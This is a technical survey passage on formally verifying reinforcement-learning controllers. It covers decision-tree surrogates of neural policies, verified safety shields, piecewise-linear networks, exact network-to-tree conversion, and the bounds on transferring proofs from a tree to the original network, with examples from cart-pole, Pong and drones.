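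### Why trees are easier to verify

Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree covers a box of inputs, and the tree takes the same action everywhere in that box. To find out which actions are possible in a region, a verifier only has to check which boxes the region overlaps. This gives an exact answer, whereas a verifier for a ReLU network has to rely on loose bounds or work through a huge number of on/off patterns of its units.

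Suppose a robot must stay on a track that runs from 0 to 3 metres. Its tree moves it 1 metre right if its position is at most 1, and half a metre left otherwise. From positions between 0 and 1, the robot moves to positions between 1 and 2, and from positions between 1 and 3, it moves to positions between 0.5 and 2.5. It is therefore still on the track after one step. The same calculation applies to every later step, which proves that the robot never leaves the track, however long it runs. A set of states that a controller cannot leave once inside is called an inductive invariant.

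The method also works in more dimensions if the environment follows linear formulas, possibly different ones in different regions. Bastani and colleagues divide the states into pieces $S_1, \dots, S_k$, so that each piece has one action and one formula $\beta_i$ for the next state. A step of the run then becomes a set of constraints, one for each piece:

$$s_{t-1} \in S_i \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = \beta_i^{\top} s_{t-1}$$

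They write out these constraints for each step of a fixed-length run, add the condition that the run goes wrong, and give them all to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver. If the constraints have no solution, no run of that length can go wrong.

### The toy Pong proof

A game of toy Pong can go on forever, so checking it step by step would never finish. Bastani and colleagues instead prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so even the slowest ball can travel from top to bottom and back in 40 steps. A ball that gets past the paddle ends the game and never returns. Since every ball returns, and each return starts a new 40-step period, the controller never loses.

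They could simplify the check further by having the solver consider only balls that start out moving down, and show only that the ball is moving up by the end. A ball that has bounced off the paddle will reach the upper half without help from the controller.

The tree has 31 nodes, 15 of which are comparisons, so 40 decisions involve at most 600 comparisons. The same number of decisions by the 600-unit network it copies would involve 24,000 on/off states.

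In the counterexample that Z3 found for this tree, the ball begins near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. The original network did not lose from this start, so the tree had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix it either by adding a comparison at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After each repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Every check took less than 5 seconds.

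The extra comparison changes the controller but not the game, so the proof applies to the original game. Lengthening the paddle instead changes the game, and the unrepaired tree can still lose with the original paddle.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

The cart-pole proof covers much less. The controller had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole lean beyond a set limit. Bastani and colleagues had no invariant for this task, so they checked only the first ten steps, starting from states where all four inputs lie between −0.05 and 0.05. They also replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds.

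Ten steps last a fifth of a second in the standard simulator. Even a controller that always pushes the same way takes about nine steps to drop the pole, so surviving ten is weak evidence that a controller can balance it. The team also did not bound the error of the linear approximation, so the proof does not extend to the simulator itself.

They also report a proof of stability for cart-pole, meaning that the controller brings the pole back to rest instead of just keeping it from falling. Neither the original network nor the tree copied from it was stable, so they copied a classical control method that calculates its actions from the equations of motion. The new tree has three nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf. To prove it stable, they found a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps shrinking until the system is at rest. The proof took 3.9 seconds and covers all starting states in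 which each input is within 0.03 of zero, again for an approximation of the motion.

### Robustness in Atari Pong

Only one of the trees that Bastani and colleagues verified, the one for Atari Pong, came from a DQN. They had no model of the game, so they measured only how far the features of a state can change before the tree's action changes.

With a tree, the answer is the shortest distance from the current state to the box of any leaf with a different action. A small linear program finds the distance to each of these boxes. For the 769-node tree, the calculation took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five randomly chosen states, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The much larger tree that plain DAgger needed for the same score took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

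The network verifier Reluplex, run on the same five states for comparison, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also computed the distance only to within 0.1, while the tree method was accurate to within 0.00001.

These timings do not compare the DQN with its tree. The DQN reads pixels, so Bastani and colleagues trained a separate policy-gradient network on the hand-made features and ran Reluplex on that instead. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, that the two timings come from very different software. Bound-propagation tools have overtaken solvers like Reluplex since 2018, so the old timings probably exaggerate the present gap. The tree still has an advantage in principle, because its boxes need no approximation.

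| Tree | Oracle | What Bastani and colleagues proved |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | Policy-gradient network | After a repair, the controller never loses |
| Cart-pole, moving right | Policy-gradient network | The pole stays up for ten steps of linearised motion |
| Cart-pole, balancing | Classical controller | The pole returns to rest from a small region |
| Atari Pong | DQN | Small changes at five states do not alter the action |

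### Longer proofs for trees copied from a DQN

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) showed that the ten-step limit matters, using a verifier that can follow trees for much longer. As in the robot calculation above, the verifier follows boxes of reachable states step by step, and it cuts them along the tree's thresholds. To limit the number of boxes, it discards any box that lies inside another with the same action.

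The team used VIPER to extract 21 trees, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128, from a cart-pole DQN. They could not prove any of the trees safe for 200 steps. They found actual runs in which 20 of the trees failed within that time, but found neither a proof nor a failure for the remaining tree.

Three of the 21 trees averaged at least 490 out of 500 in a test of 30 episodes. One of these, a tree of depth 10, failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. All three trees also passed the ten-step check, so that check did not reveal the problem either.

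As with networks, a proof can fail even though the controller is safe. The verifier handles the tree's thresholds exactly, but it has to enclose the next states in a slightly larger box. The excess is typically at most 0.02% of the box's width per step, but the enlarged box may just cross a threshold and add a piece with a different action. These pieces accumulate and can use up the computer's memory. König and colleagues can also enclose the states in slanted shapes called zonotopes, which follow linear motion exactly. But the tree's thresholds cut zonotopes into pieces that are no longer zonotopes, so the verifier has to approximate when it applies the tree instead of when it models the environment.

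They also use failed proofs to improve trees. Their method traces a violation back to the states that led to it, then starts half of the next round of training episodes there. They applied it to trees they had trained by reinforcement learning instead of by copying a network. On cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 for the same amount of retraining from ordinary starts. The average score fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the training episodes ended at step 200. They could not prove any tree safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

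The results were much better on Mountain Car, which has only two inputs. In a version with continuous actions, 53 of 60 training runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every standard start, compared with 46 of 60 without the extra starts.

### Running the tree instead of the network

A developer who deploys a verified tree in place of the network doesn't need to check how closely the tree follows the network, because the proof applies directly to the running controller. This guarantee holds as long as the environment behaves like the model used in the proof.

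The deployed controller may include more than the tree, however. A tree that plays Atari Pong needs the ball's position and velocity, so another program has to extract them from the screen. A proof about the tree does not cover errors in that program. If the program mistakes part of the score display for the ball, the tree may move the paddle to the wrong place while satisfying every property the auditor has proved.

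A tree may also earn less reward than the network it replaces. Bastani and colleagues' tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, earned only about 4% less reward than the network, but it was far too large for a person to read.

Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler controllers, including ordinary trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and small networks. On classic control tasks such as cart-pole, the simpler controllers almost always matched the original networks. On simulated robots, and on Atari games described by lists of objects, they did worse than the originals on average. Trees did best on the Atari games, while small networks did best on classic control. About 35,000 of the controllers were for classic control and only about 400 for Atari, so there is much less evidence on games.

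*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports more favorable results. Its method, INTERPRETER, converts networks into short programs built from oblique comparisons. The paper reports that these programs match their oracles and that people can edit them. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a method can do well on selected tasks while copies of many kinds and sizes do worse on average.

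A surrogate sometimes gets a higher reward than the network it was copied from. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) compared a PPO network with a tree copied from it on 100 test episodes. The tree's average reward was 5,584 and the network's was 4,530, mainly because the tree kept the grid running for about 22% more steps. In one scenario, though, the tree briefly pushed a power line well over its limit. An operator could reasonably prefer the tree based on these results, but would still need a separate proof or test for overloads.

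### Training trees and programs directly

A developer who plans to deploy a tree may not need to train a network first. Early attempts to train trees directly did poorly, partly because gradient descent needs smooth changes and a threshold gives a yes-or-no answer. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called SYMPOL. The tree makes strict yes-or-no comparisons when it acts, while the training program treats each comparison as a smooth curve when calculating how to adjust the thresholds. A neural network still estimates values during training, but the developer can discard it afterwards.

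The trees average about 50 nodes, while Marton and colleagues report about 1,000 for VIPER's. They also avoid the loss of reward that can occur when a developer converts a trained network into a tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL earned significantly more than other ways of learning tree policies on several tasks, including Lunar Lander. However, none of the SYMPOL trees that König and colleagues retrained was safe at the start. Training a readable controller directly solves the fidelity problem, but the developer still has to verify the result.

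Other work uses the network as a guide. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaved similarly. The program drove more smoothly than the network and adapted better to unfamiliar tracks. But according to Bastani and colleagues, networks outperformed such programs even on cart-pole. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) tested decision trees with 3 to 31 comparisons for heating control. Trees grown only where more detail was needed came closer to the network's reward than trees of the same size with every branch filled in.

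### Networks made of linear pieces

A developer can also design a neural network so that it is easy to verify. In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, divided the states into a grid of cells and trained a network that uses a single linear formula in each cell. For two inputs, the action is

$$a = b + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2$$

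The network calculates $b$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ using only the edges of the cell, so all states in a cell share the same three numbers. After training, the developer runs the network once per cell and writes down the formulas. These formulas describe the controller exactly, so a proof about them is also a proof about the network.

Training used DDPG, which suits continuous actions, and produced rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks. On cart-pole, the controller needed 16 cells, while one with a constant action in each cell needed 254. Tian and colleagues verified their cart-pole controller in 151 seconds. Two leading tools, Polar and Verisig 2.0, stopped after 20 steps on an ordinary cart-pole network because the errors in their bounds had become too large.

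The hardest test was a simulated quadrotor with 12 inputs. Tian and colleagues followed its possible states for 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, whereas the other tools completed only two steps in two hours. On simpler tasks, their method was up to 438 times faster. The compared controllers were trained separately and may take different routes to the goal, which could explain some of the difference in verification time. The quadrotor also reached its reward target with a single cell, meaning one linear formula for each of its three control signals, so the task did not require a complicated controller.

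The design is useful only to someone who is about to train a controller, because an auditor who receives a finished DQN cannot convert it to this form without training a new one.

### Keeping the network behind a shield

A developer who wants to keep the network's performance can use a verified program as a shield, which monitors the network's actions and replaces dangerous ones. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) built such shields for policy-gradient networks with continuous actions.

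Their first step is to copy the network into a very simple program. For balancing a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the program applies a force of

$$-12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

The next step is to prove this program safe by finding an inductive invariant. A solver looks for a function $E$ that meets three conditions:

- $E$ is above zero in every unsafe state.
- $E$ is at or below zero in every starting state.
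- $E$ never rises when the program takes a step.

During a run under the program's control, the function's value starts at or below zero and never rises, so the run cannot reach an unsafe state. If the solver cannot find such a function for all starting states, the method tries a smaller set of them and creates another program for the rest. The cart-pole shield needed four programs.

The network then controls the system. At each step, the shield predicts where the network's action would lead. If $E$ would still be at or below zero, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action, which keeps $E$ at or below zero. The system therefore remains in the safe set whichever action the network chooses. This argument does not depend on how the network was trained, so it would also hold for a DQN if the program chose from the DQN's list of actions.

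In one test, Zhu and colleagues required the pendulum to stay within 30 degrees of upright, a stricter limit than the network was trained for. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone broke the limit 41 times. With the shield, it never broke the limit, and the shield replaced only 414 of the five million actions.

| Task | Failures without the shield | Actions replaced | Added running time | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
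|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Oscillator, 18 inputs | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The last two columns show why a developer might keep the network. The verified programs were safe, but the shielded networks brought the system to a steady state faster in all 15 of the team's tasks, sometimes much faster but often only slightly.

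The shield may replace a harmless action, because the safe set contains only states that the solver could prove safe. On the oscillator, Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the replacements prevented an unsafe action. Auditors can still use the log of replaced actions to choose states in which to test the network.

Other shields are much slower to run. Corsi and colleagues used a shield based on logical rules for their navigation controllers. It prevented every collision and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but running it at each step made the controllers 31 to 40 times slower. They therefore verify the network first, region by region, and activate the shield only in regions where they could not prove the network safe. Proofs for some regions are thus useful even if the network as a whole fails verification.

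### What each arrangement certifies

All of these proofs depend on the model of the environment. They differ in which controller they cover.

| What controls the system | What the proof certifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The network, with a tree verified separately | The tree | None while running |
| The verified tree | The running controller | Lower reward on some tasks |
| A network made of linear pieces | The running controller | Training a new network |
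| The network with a verified shield | Network and shield together | Extra computation, and some harmless actions blocked |

A shield's certificate applies only while the shield is running. If an engineer removes the shield to save time, the network is as dangerous as before. The certificate still holds if the network changes, because the shield checks every action. A developer could therefore retrain a shielded DQN without repeating the proof, though its performance might change.

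### Whether readable controllers should replace networks

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. For simple control tasks, the evidence supports her. Small decision trees match networks on cart-pole and Mountain Car, and a few linear formulas can fly the simulated quadrotor. A developer who keeps a deep network for such a task has a controller that is harder to verify and earns little or no extra reward.

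A controller that is easy to read can still be unsafe. One of König and colleagues' three high-scoring trees had a depth of only 3, so it had at most eight leaves. A person could read all its rules in a minute, but it still dropped the pole in some runs. The mistake comes from the effect of many pushes in a row, which is hard to see in the rules. A small tree is useful in practice because a verifier can find such runs, and a developer can then repair the tree.

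A verifier can handle a controller that people would struggle to read. A computer can measure distances to thousands of boxes, while *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) points out that even a tree with five comparisons takes effort to follow, because a reader has to trace each path separately. But Kohler and colleagues note that to understand a single decision, a reader needs to follow only one path, however large the tree is. A developer should therefore decide whether people need to understand the whole controller, check individual actions, or rely on a proof.

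Replacing the network with a tree is hardest to justify when no small tree performs well. The tree for Half-cheetah needed nearly 10,000 nodes, and copies of networks for simulated robots performed worse than the originals on average. For such tasks, a shield can preserve most of the network's performance if the developer has a good model of the environment.

Controllers that read pixels remain the hardest case. A tree needs a separate program to identify the objects on the screen. A grid that divides each pixel value's range in just two would have $2^{28{,}224}$ cells for the Atari network, so Tian and colleagues' design would not work on raw images. Zhu and colleagues' shield has to predict the next state, and Bastani and colleagues had no model for predicting it in Atari Pong.

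## Whether a proof about the surrogate holds for the network

If the network stays in control, an auditor needs to know what a proof about the tree establishes about the network. In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues' network did not lose from the starting state where its tree lost, but they say in a footnote that they cannot know whether it would lose from another. The proof for the repaired tree therefore did not show that the network was safe.

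That network was trained with policy gradients, but Abdelzad and colleagues make the same objection about DQNs. They point out that papers that verify a tree do not verify the DQN, even when their titles suggest they do, and that a property proved for the tree may not hold for the DQN. They are right, but an auditor can still transfer a weaker result by measuring how often the two controllers choose different actions.

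### A bound from the first disagreement

Suppose the network and the tree start in the same state and face the same random events, such as the same slips on the ice in Frozen Lake. They pass through identical states until they first choose different actions. If the network fails within $T$ steps and the tree does not, they must have disagreed somewhere in the run. Therefore

$$P(\text{network fails}) \leq P(\text{tree fails}) + P(D_T)$$

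where $D_T$ means that the two disagree at least once within $T$ steps. If the auditor has proved that the tree never fails, the first term on the right is zero. The same argument works for any property of the first $T$ steps, such as reaching a goal in time.

The chance of a first disagreement at a given step is at most the chance that the two controllers disagree in the state the tree has reached by then. Adding up these chances over all the steps gives

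$$P(D_T) \leq T\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average disagreement rate in the states of the tree's runs. The auditor can also use the rate from the network's runs, because $P(D_T)$ is the same whichever controller is driving, as the theorem about NPL shows.

With a disagreement rate of 1% and runs of 200 steps, the bound on the added risk is 200 × 0.01 = 2, which gives no information because a probability is at most 1. For the bound to limit the added risk to 1%, the two controllers could disagree in only one state out of 20,000.

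Multiplying by $T$ is pessimistic because it counts a run with ten disagreements ten times. Disagreements may cluster in a few runs, so the auditor should measure the share of diverging runs directly, as with NPL.

Even the exact share can greatly overstate the risk. In cart-pole, most first disagreements are probably near-ties between actions, and the network keeps the pole up afterward. But a network that failed after every disagreement would have the same $P(D_T)$, so the bound has to cover that case too.

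Bastani and colleagues' formula for lost reward suggests a more precise version. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, the formula gives the exact difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities of failure, and disagreements that do not affect the chance of failure add nothing to it. But the formula then requires the network's probability of failing from each state, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. The DQN's Q-values cannot replace these probabilities because Q-values estimate reward.

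### How many runs the transfer needs

If the true probability of divergence is $p$, the chance that an auditor sees no disagreement in $n$ fresh runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. An auditor who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that $P(D_T)$ is at most about $3/n$, or about 0.1% for 3,000 runs.

By the same calculation, if the network completes $n$ runs without failing, its failure probability is at most about $3/n$ at the same confidence, and the auditor doesn't need a tree to show this. This direct test is also easier to pass than a test of whether the tree and the network agree, because harmless disagreements don't count as failures. For a single property, the tree therefore offers no statistical advantage.

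The surrogate offers some advantage when the auditor has many properties to check. After 3,000 runs without a disagreement, every property proved of the tree carries over to the network with at most 0.1% added risk. The auditor could instead check 3,000 recorded runs of the network against each property, but each check is another chance to be misled by luck. To be 95% confident in 18 such limits at once, the auditor would need about 5,900 runs, because the usual correction replaces $3/n$ with about $5.9/n$.

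The difference is greater for properties the auditor thinks of later. If the auditor chooses a property after seeing in the records that no run broke it, the $3/n$ limit is not valid for that property. A proof of the property for the tree would still carry over to the network with the original 0.1%.

The tree can also make the test safer. Since $P(D_T)$ does not depend on which of the two controls the machine, the verified tree can do so while the network receives the same states and outputs the actions it would have taken. The auditor can then put an upper bound on the network's failure probability without putting it in control, which a direct test cannot do. Abdelzad and colleagues' proof also covers runs that end early, so the method works for tasks like cart-pole.

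The runs must be new, because runs used to train the tree or to choose the best of several trees will make the agreement look better than it is.

The result also applies only to the distribution of start states used in the test. A proof about the surrogate may cover every start in a region, but after the transfer to the network it shows only that a randomly chosen start leads to failure with a probability of at most 0.1%. One of König and colleagues' trees failed from 12 of 100 million random starts. A network could differ from a perfectly safe tree on an equally small set of starts, and 3,000 test runs would almost certainly include none of them.

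### Proving agreement leaf by leaf

Instead of sampling, an auditor can prove that the two controllers agree. Each leaf of the tree assigns one action to a box of inputs. For every other action, a network verifier can check whether the box contains an input where the network scores that action at least as high as the leaf's. Bastani and colleagues' 769-node tree for Atari Pong has 385 leaves and three actions, so this takes 385 × 2 = 770 queries. If no such input exists in any box, the tree and the network always choose the same action, and any proof about one also holds for the other.

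The auditor could not run these queries on the Pong DQN itself. The DQN takes images as input, while the tree takes seven features, and no simple formula describes all the images that belong to a leaf of the tree.

The queries make sense when both models read the same inputs, as in cart-pole. Reluplex needed roughly ten minutes for some single states of Bastani and colleagues' feature-based Pong network. At that rate, 770 queries would take more than five days on one machine. Newer verifiers are faster, but a leaf's box can be much larger than the neighbourhood of a single state.

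The tree and the network are unlikely to agree everywhere, because the network's boundaries between actions usually slant across the tree's boxes. The auditor can split a box that fails the check and check the pieces, but some thin boxes along the boundaries will always remain. In those boxes, the auditor can let the tree take any action that the verifier could not rule out, then repeat the proof about whole runs. If no sequence of permitted actions leads to a failure, the network is safe, since it always chooses a permitted action.

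This approach would use the network verifier only for single decisions, where it works best, and the tree for long runs. But each visit to a mixed box adds another branch to the proof, and a cart-pole run spends much of its time near a boundary. Neither Bastani and colleagues nor Abdelzad and colleagues tried this.

Safety may not require the network to agree with the tree. In the earlier example of a robot on a 3-metre track, the tree moves the robot 1 metre right from positions up to 1 and half a metre left otherwise. If the network follows the same rule but switches at 1.4, it disagrees with the tree on 13% of the track, but it moves the robot from there to positions between 2 and 2.4, which are still on the track. The tree's inductive invariant is therefore an invariant for the network too. An auditor who has found an invariant for the tree can use the verifier to check whether the network's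 actions also keep the system inside it, without checking whether they match the tree's.

### Converting the network exactly

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) calculate a tree from the network's weights instead of training it on examples (*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*). Their method works on fully connected ReLU networks that choose the action with the highest output, so it could convert a plain cart-pole DQN. They call the result a soft decision tree, but each state follows only one path through it, so it works like an oblique tree.

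The two-neuron robot from the discussion of verifiers shows the procedure. In the version with the fault, its units and Q-values are

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, 2 - x)$$

$$Q_{\text{forward}} = h_1 - h_2, \qquad Q_{\text{turn}} = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$$

The algorithm first splits the inputs at $x = 0$, where $h_1$ switches on. Below 0, the turn action always has the higher value, so this side becomes a leaf. Above 0, $h_2$ switches off at $x = 2$, so the algorithm splits there. Between 0 and 2, the action with the higher value changes at 1.75, so the algorithm makes its last split there.

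| Distance | Units switched on | Turn minus forward | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | $h_2$ | $3.5 - 2x$ | Turn |
| 0 to 1.75 | Both | $3.5 - 2x$ | Turn |
| 1.75 to 2 | Both | $3.5 - 2x$ | Forward |
| 2 or more | $h_1$ | $-0.5$ | Forward |

Both units could be off only if the distance were at most 0 and at least 2. Before each split, the algorithm uses linear programs to check that both sides contain possible inputs, so it never creates this branch.

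Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every input, provided that both break ties the same way. A developer can therefore verify the tree and run the network, which would not be justified if the tree were only an approximate copy.

The tree may be very large, however. For a network with $n$ inputs, $m$ actions and hidden layers of widths $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the number of leaves is at most

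$$2^{m-1} \prod_{l} \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{w_l}{k}$$

With a fixed number of inputs and layers, the limit on the number of leaves in the tree grows as a power of the layer width rather than exponentially, but that power rises with the number of inputs. For a cart-pole network with two layers of 64 units, the limit is about 900 billion leaves. The actual tree could be far smaller, but for a network that reads 28,224 pixel values, the limit is too high to rule out an unmanageably large tree.

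The team tested much smaller networks. The cart-pole controllers they verified included networks with one or two layers of eight units, and every conversion in the study took less than a minute. They then compared how long a solver took to verify each network and its equivalent tree.

Even the smallest case was difficult to check when a whole run was written as a single problem. For a Mountain Car network with one hidden unit, the solver exceeded its limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) on runs of more than 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it reached 64 steps. On cart-pole, the solver could not check any controller beyond ten steps.

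A second method encloses the reachable states in a box after every one or two steps. It handled 200 steps of Mountain Car and 25 of cart-pole. Using the tree made it up to 21 times faster on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. The Mountain Car runs all started at rest within a strip of positions 0.01 wide, so these proofs cover a small part of the task.

Exact conversion solves the fidelity problem but loses most of the benefit of a small model, because the tree inherits all the network's irregularities and every comparison combines several inputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, include compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the tasks that optimisation solvers can handle. They also report that leading mixed-integer solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early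 2000s, partly through better hardware. Faster solvers may extend exact methods to larger networks, but they cannot simplify a complicated policy.

### Learned models with error bounds

Proofs about whole runs also need a model of the environment, which an auditor may not have. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) describes a method for learning one from runs of a trained network. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, gives each state a short binary code. The method also learns a simpler policy that chooses actions based on the codes, and the probabilities of moving from one code to another. There are finitely many codes, so a program such as Storm can calculate the probability of failure in the learned model.

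The learned model is only approximate, so the method limits its error. Let $L_P$ be the average error in the model's predictions of the next code, measured while the simpler policy runs in the real environment. Then the average difference between the real and modelled probabilities of reaching a forbidden state is at most

$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

These probabilities are discounted, so a failure counts for less the later it happens. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 99 times the prediction error $L_P$, so the error must be no more than about 0.0001 to keep the bound below one percentage point. Delgrange and colleagues' formula for sample sizes gives about 219 million steps to estimate the error to that precision with 95% confidence.

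The error estimated from samples also includes unpredictability. If a code leads to either of two others with equal probability, a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5 and still gets an error of 0.5. This can happen even in cart-pole, whose physics is not random, because states with the same code may lead to different codes. The bound is therefore useful only if the next code is almost always predictable.

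For an audit, the more important limitation is that the guarantee covers the simpler policy, not the original network. The method connects the learned model to the real environment but doesn't connect the simpler policy to the network, so an auditor would still have to measure how often those two diverge.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, build the error bounds into the training objective, whereas the earlier method reduced them only indirectly. Their method extracts policies up to ten times faster, and some of these policies outperform the original network. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that extraction removes some of the network's fragile behaviour. A developer who plans to deploy the simpler policy would welcome this, but an auditor of the original network would have a guarantee for a policy that lacks some of the weaknesses the audit is meant to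 find.

### A test case with communicating drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), by Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal, is an attempt to transfer proofs from trees to networks, tested on simulated drones. The networks are policy-gradient networks with memory, not Q-networks, but the reasoning about transfer is the same.

Five drones on a 20-by-20 grid try to capture three fixed targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 messages to drones within range. Farooq and Iqbal argue that tools such as COOL-MC that query the network directly cannot handle this kind of communication, so they chose trees. Their trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out states.

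They then translated the trees into a Markov chain for PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models. The chain uses whole numbers, so a rule such as "the distance is at most 3.5" becomes "the squared distance is at most 12". The chain also differs from the trees because it sometimes departs from their choices. At each leaf, it takes the tree's action with a probability based on how often that action was right in held-out data, 94% on average, and otherwise picks another action at random.

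Checking all the drones together would take too much memory, so each pair was checked for collisions and the probabilities were added up. If the pairwise probabilities are correct, the probability of at least one collision cannot exceed their sum. In each check, the other drones were represented by average behaviour from 1,000 recorded runs.

The model met 16 of 18 requirements in 52 minutes, including all five for safety. Its collision probability was 0.3%, below the permitted 1%. It missed the requirements for specialised roles and for capturing all the targets in time. Its probability of capturing them in time was 43.8%, below the required 50%.

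One reported success is puzzling. A separate requirement is that the drones capture at least three targets with a probability of 70%. With three targets and the same 200-step limit, this appears to be the same event as capturing all of them, yet the paper reports the requirement as met.

To check whether the results transfer, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the properties:

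| Property | Verified model | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation kept throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. The paper describes these differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own rounded figures, each of the model's values lies just outside the interval for the networks, so the differences are probably real. In all six cases the model underestimates the networks' safety. This is the safer direction for an error, but the method does not guarantee it.

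### What the bound gives for the drones

Farooq and Iqbal state the same transfer bound as above, which adds the number of steps times the disagreement rate to the collision probability. For their trees, this term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Because that exceeds 1, they call the bound vacuous and rely on the simulations instead.

The bound is even looser for the whole team, because a different move by any one drone can change the rest of the run. With five drones, the sum is 5 × 4.2 = 21. To keep the total collision probability below 1%, the bound would have to add less than 0.7 percentage points, so each tree could disagree with its network in only about one state in 143,000.

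Where the disagreements occurred partly explains the close match on safety. Only 7% of them occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68% occurred in crowded areas with at least three drones in communication range. But an auditor cannot ignore the disagreements far from other drones, because they change where the drones go next. Even if only the 7% counted, a single drone's disagreements would add about 29 percentage points (200 × 0.00147).

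If disagreements were independent, only 1.4% of runs would have none, even with a single drone. The networks and the trees therefore probably followed different paths in most runs and failed about equally often. Simulation can show similar failure rates for the properties it measures, but it gives no general reason to expect them for the other 12.

The paper's worst-case calculation for seven drones also contains an error. It assumes that each of the 21 pairwise collision probabilities could be off by up to 0.08 percentage points, for a total of 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. The paper then says that the collision probability would remain well below 1%. But 1.68 points alone is above 1%, and adding the calculated probability of 0.41% gives 2.09%. For five drones, the same method gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%, which is also above 1%.

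Assuming 0.08 points per pair may be a mistake. The figure comes from a test in which halving the recorded data changed the collision result by 0.08 points. That result seems to be the total for all pairs, since the individual pairs had probabilities of only 0.008% to 0.042%. If so, the sum for seven drones is about 0.49%, which is under the limit. However, one such test does not prove how large the change can be, so neither calculation gives a worst case.

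### What the tree adds after the simulation

Over 10,000 simulated episodes, the networks' estimated collision probability was 0.2%, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points. This is direct evidence that the networks meet the 1% limit from the tested starting states, and it does not depend on the trees.

PRISM can calculate probabilities far too small to measure by simulation, but its results for the trees are less precise when applied to the networks. If PRISM found a collision probability of one in a million for the trees, and the trees and networks never disagreed in 10,000 runs, the networks' collision probability could still be up to 0.03 percentage points higher.

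Farooq and Iqbal present the trees as models that people can inspect and verify, but they do not claim a formal guarantee for the networks. They also recommend monitoring the drones in flight. An auditor studying collisions could trace the paths to the leaves where collisions are likely, which gives subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. The auditor could use these subtrees to choose situations to test on the networks, though the paper does not report such tests.

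They also propose making the verified figures more cautious by having PRISM use a range for each estimated probability instead of a single value. They expect this would raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The range would account for uncertainty in the recorded behaviour of the other drones, but the result would still describe the trees rather than the network.

They also argue that an operator can verify the same trees again for different starting positions, such as drones that begin close together. That would be quicker than building new trees, but the 97.9% agreement comes from runs with random starting positions, and disagreements were most common in crowded areas. Before relying on the new result, the operator would have to measure the agreement again from the new positions, and could use the same runs to measure directly how often drones controlled by the networks collide.
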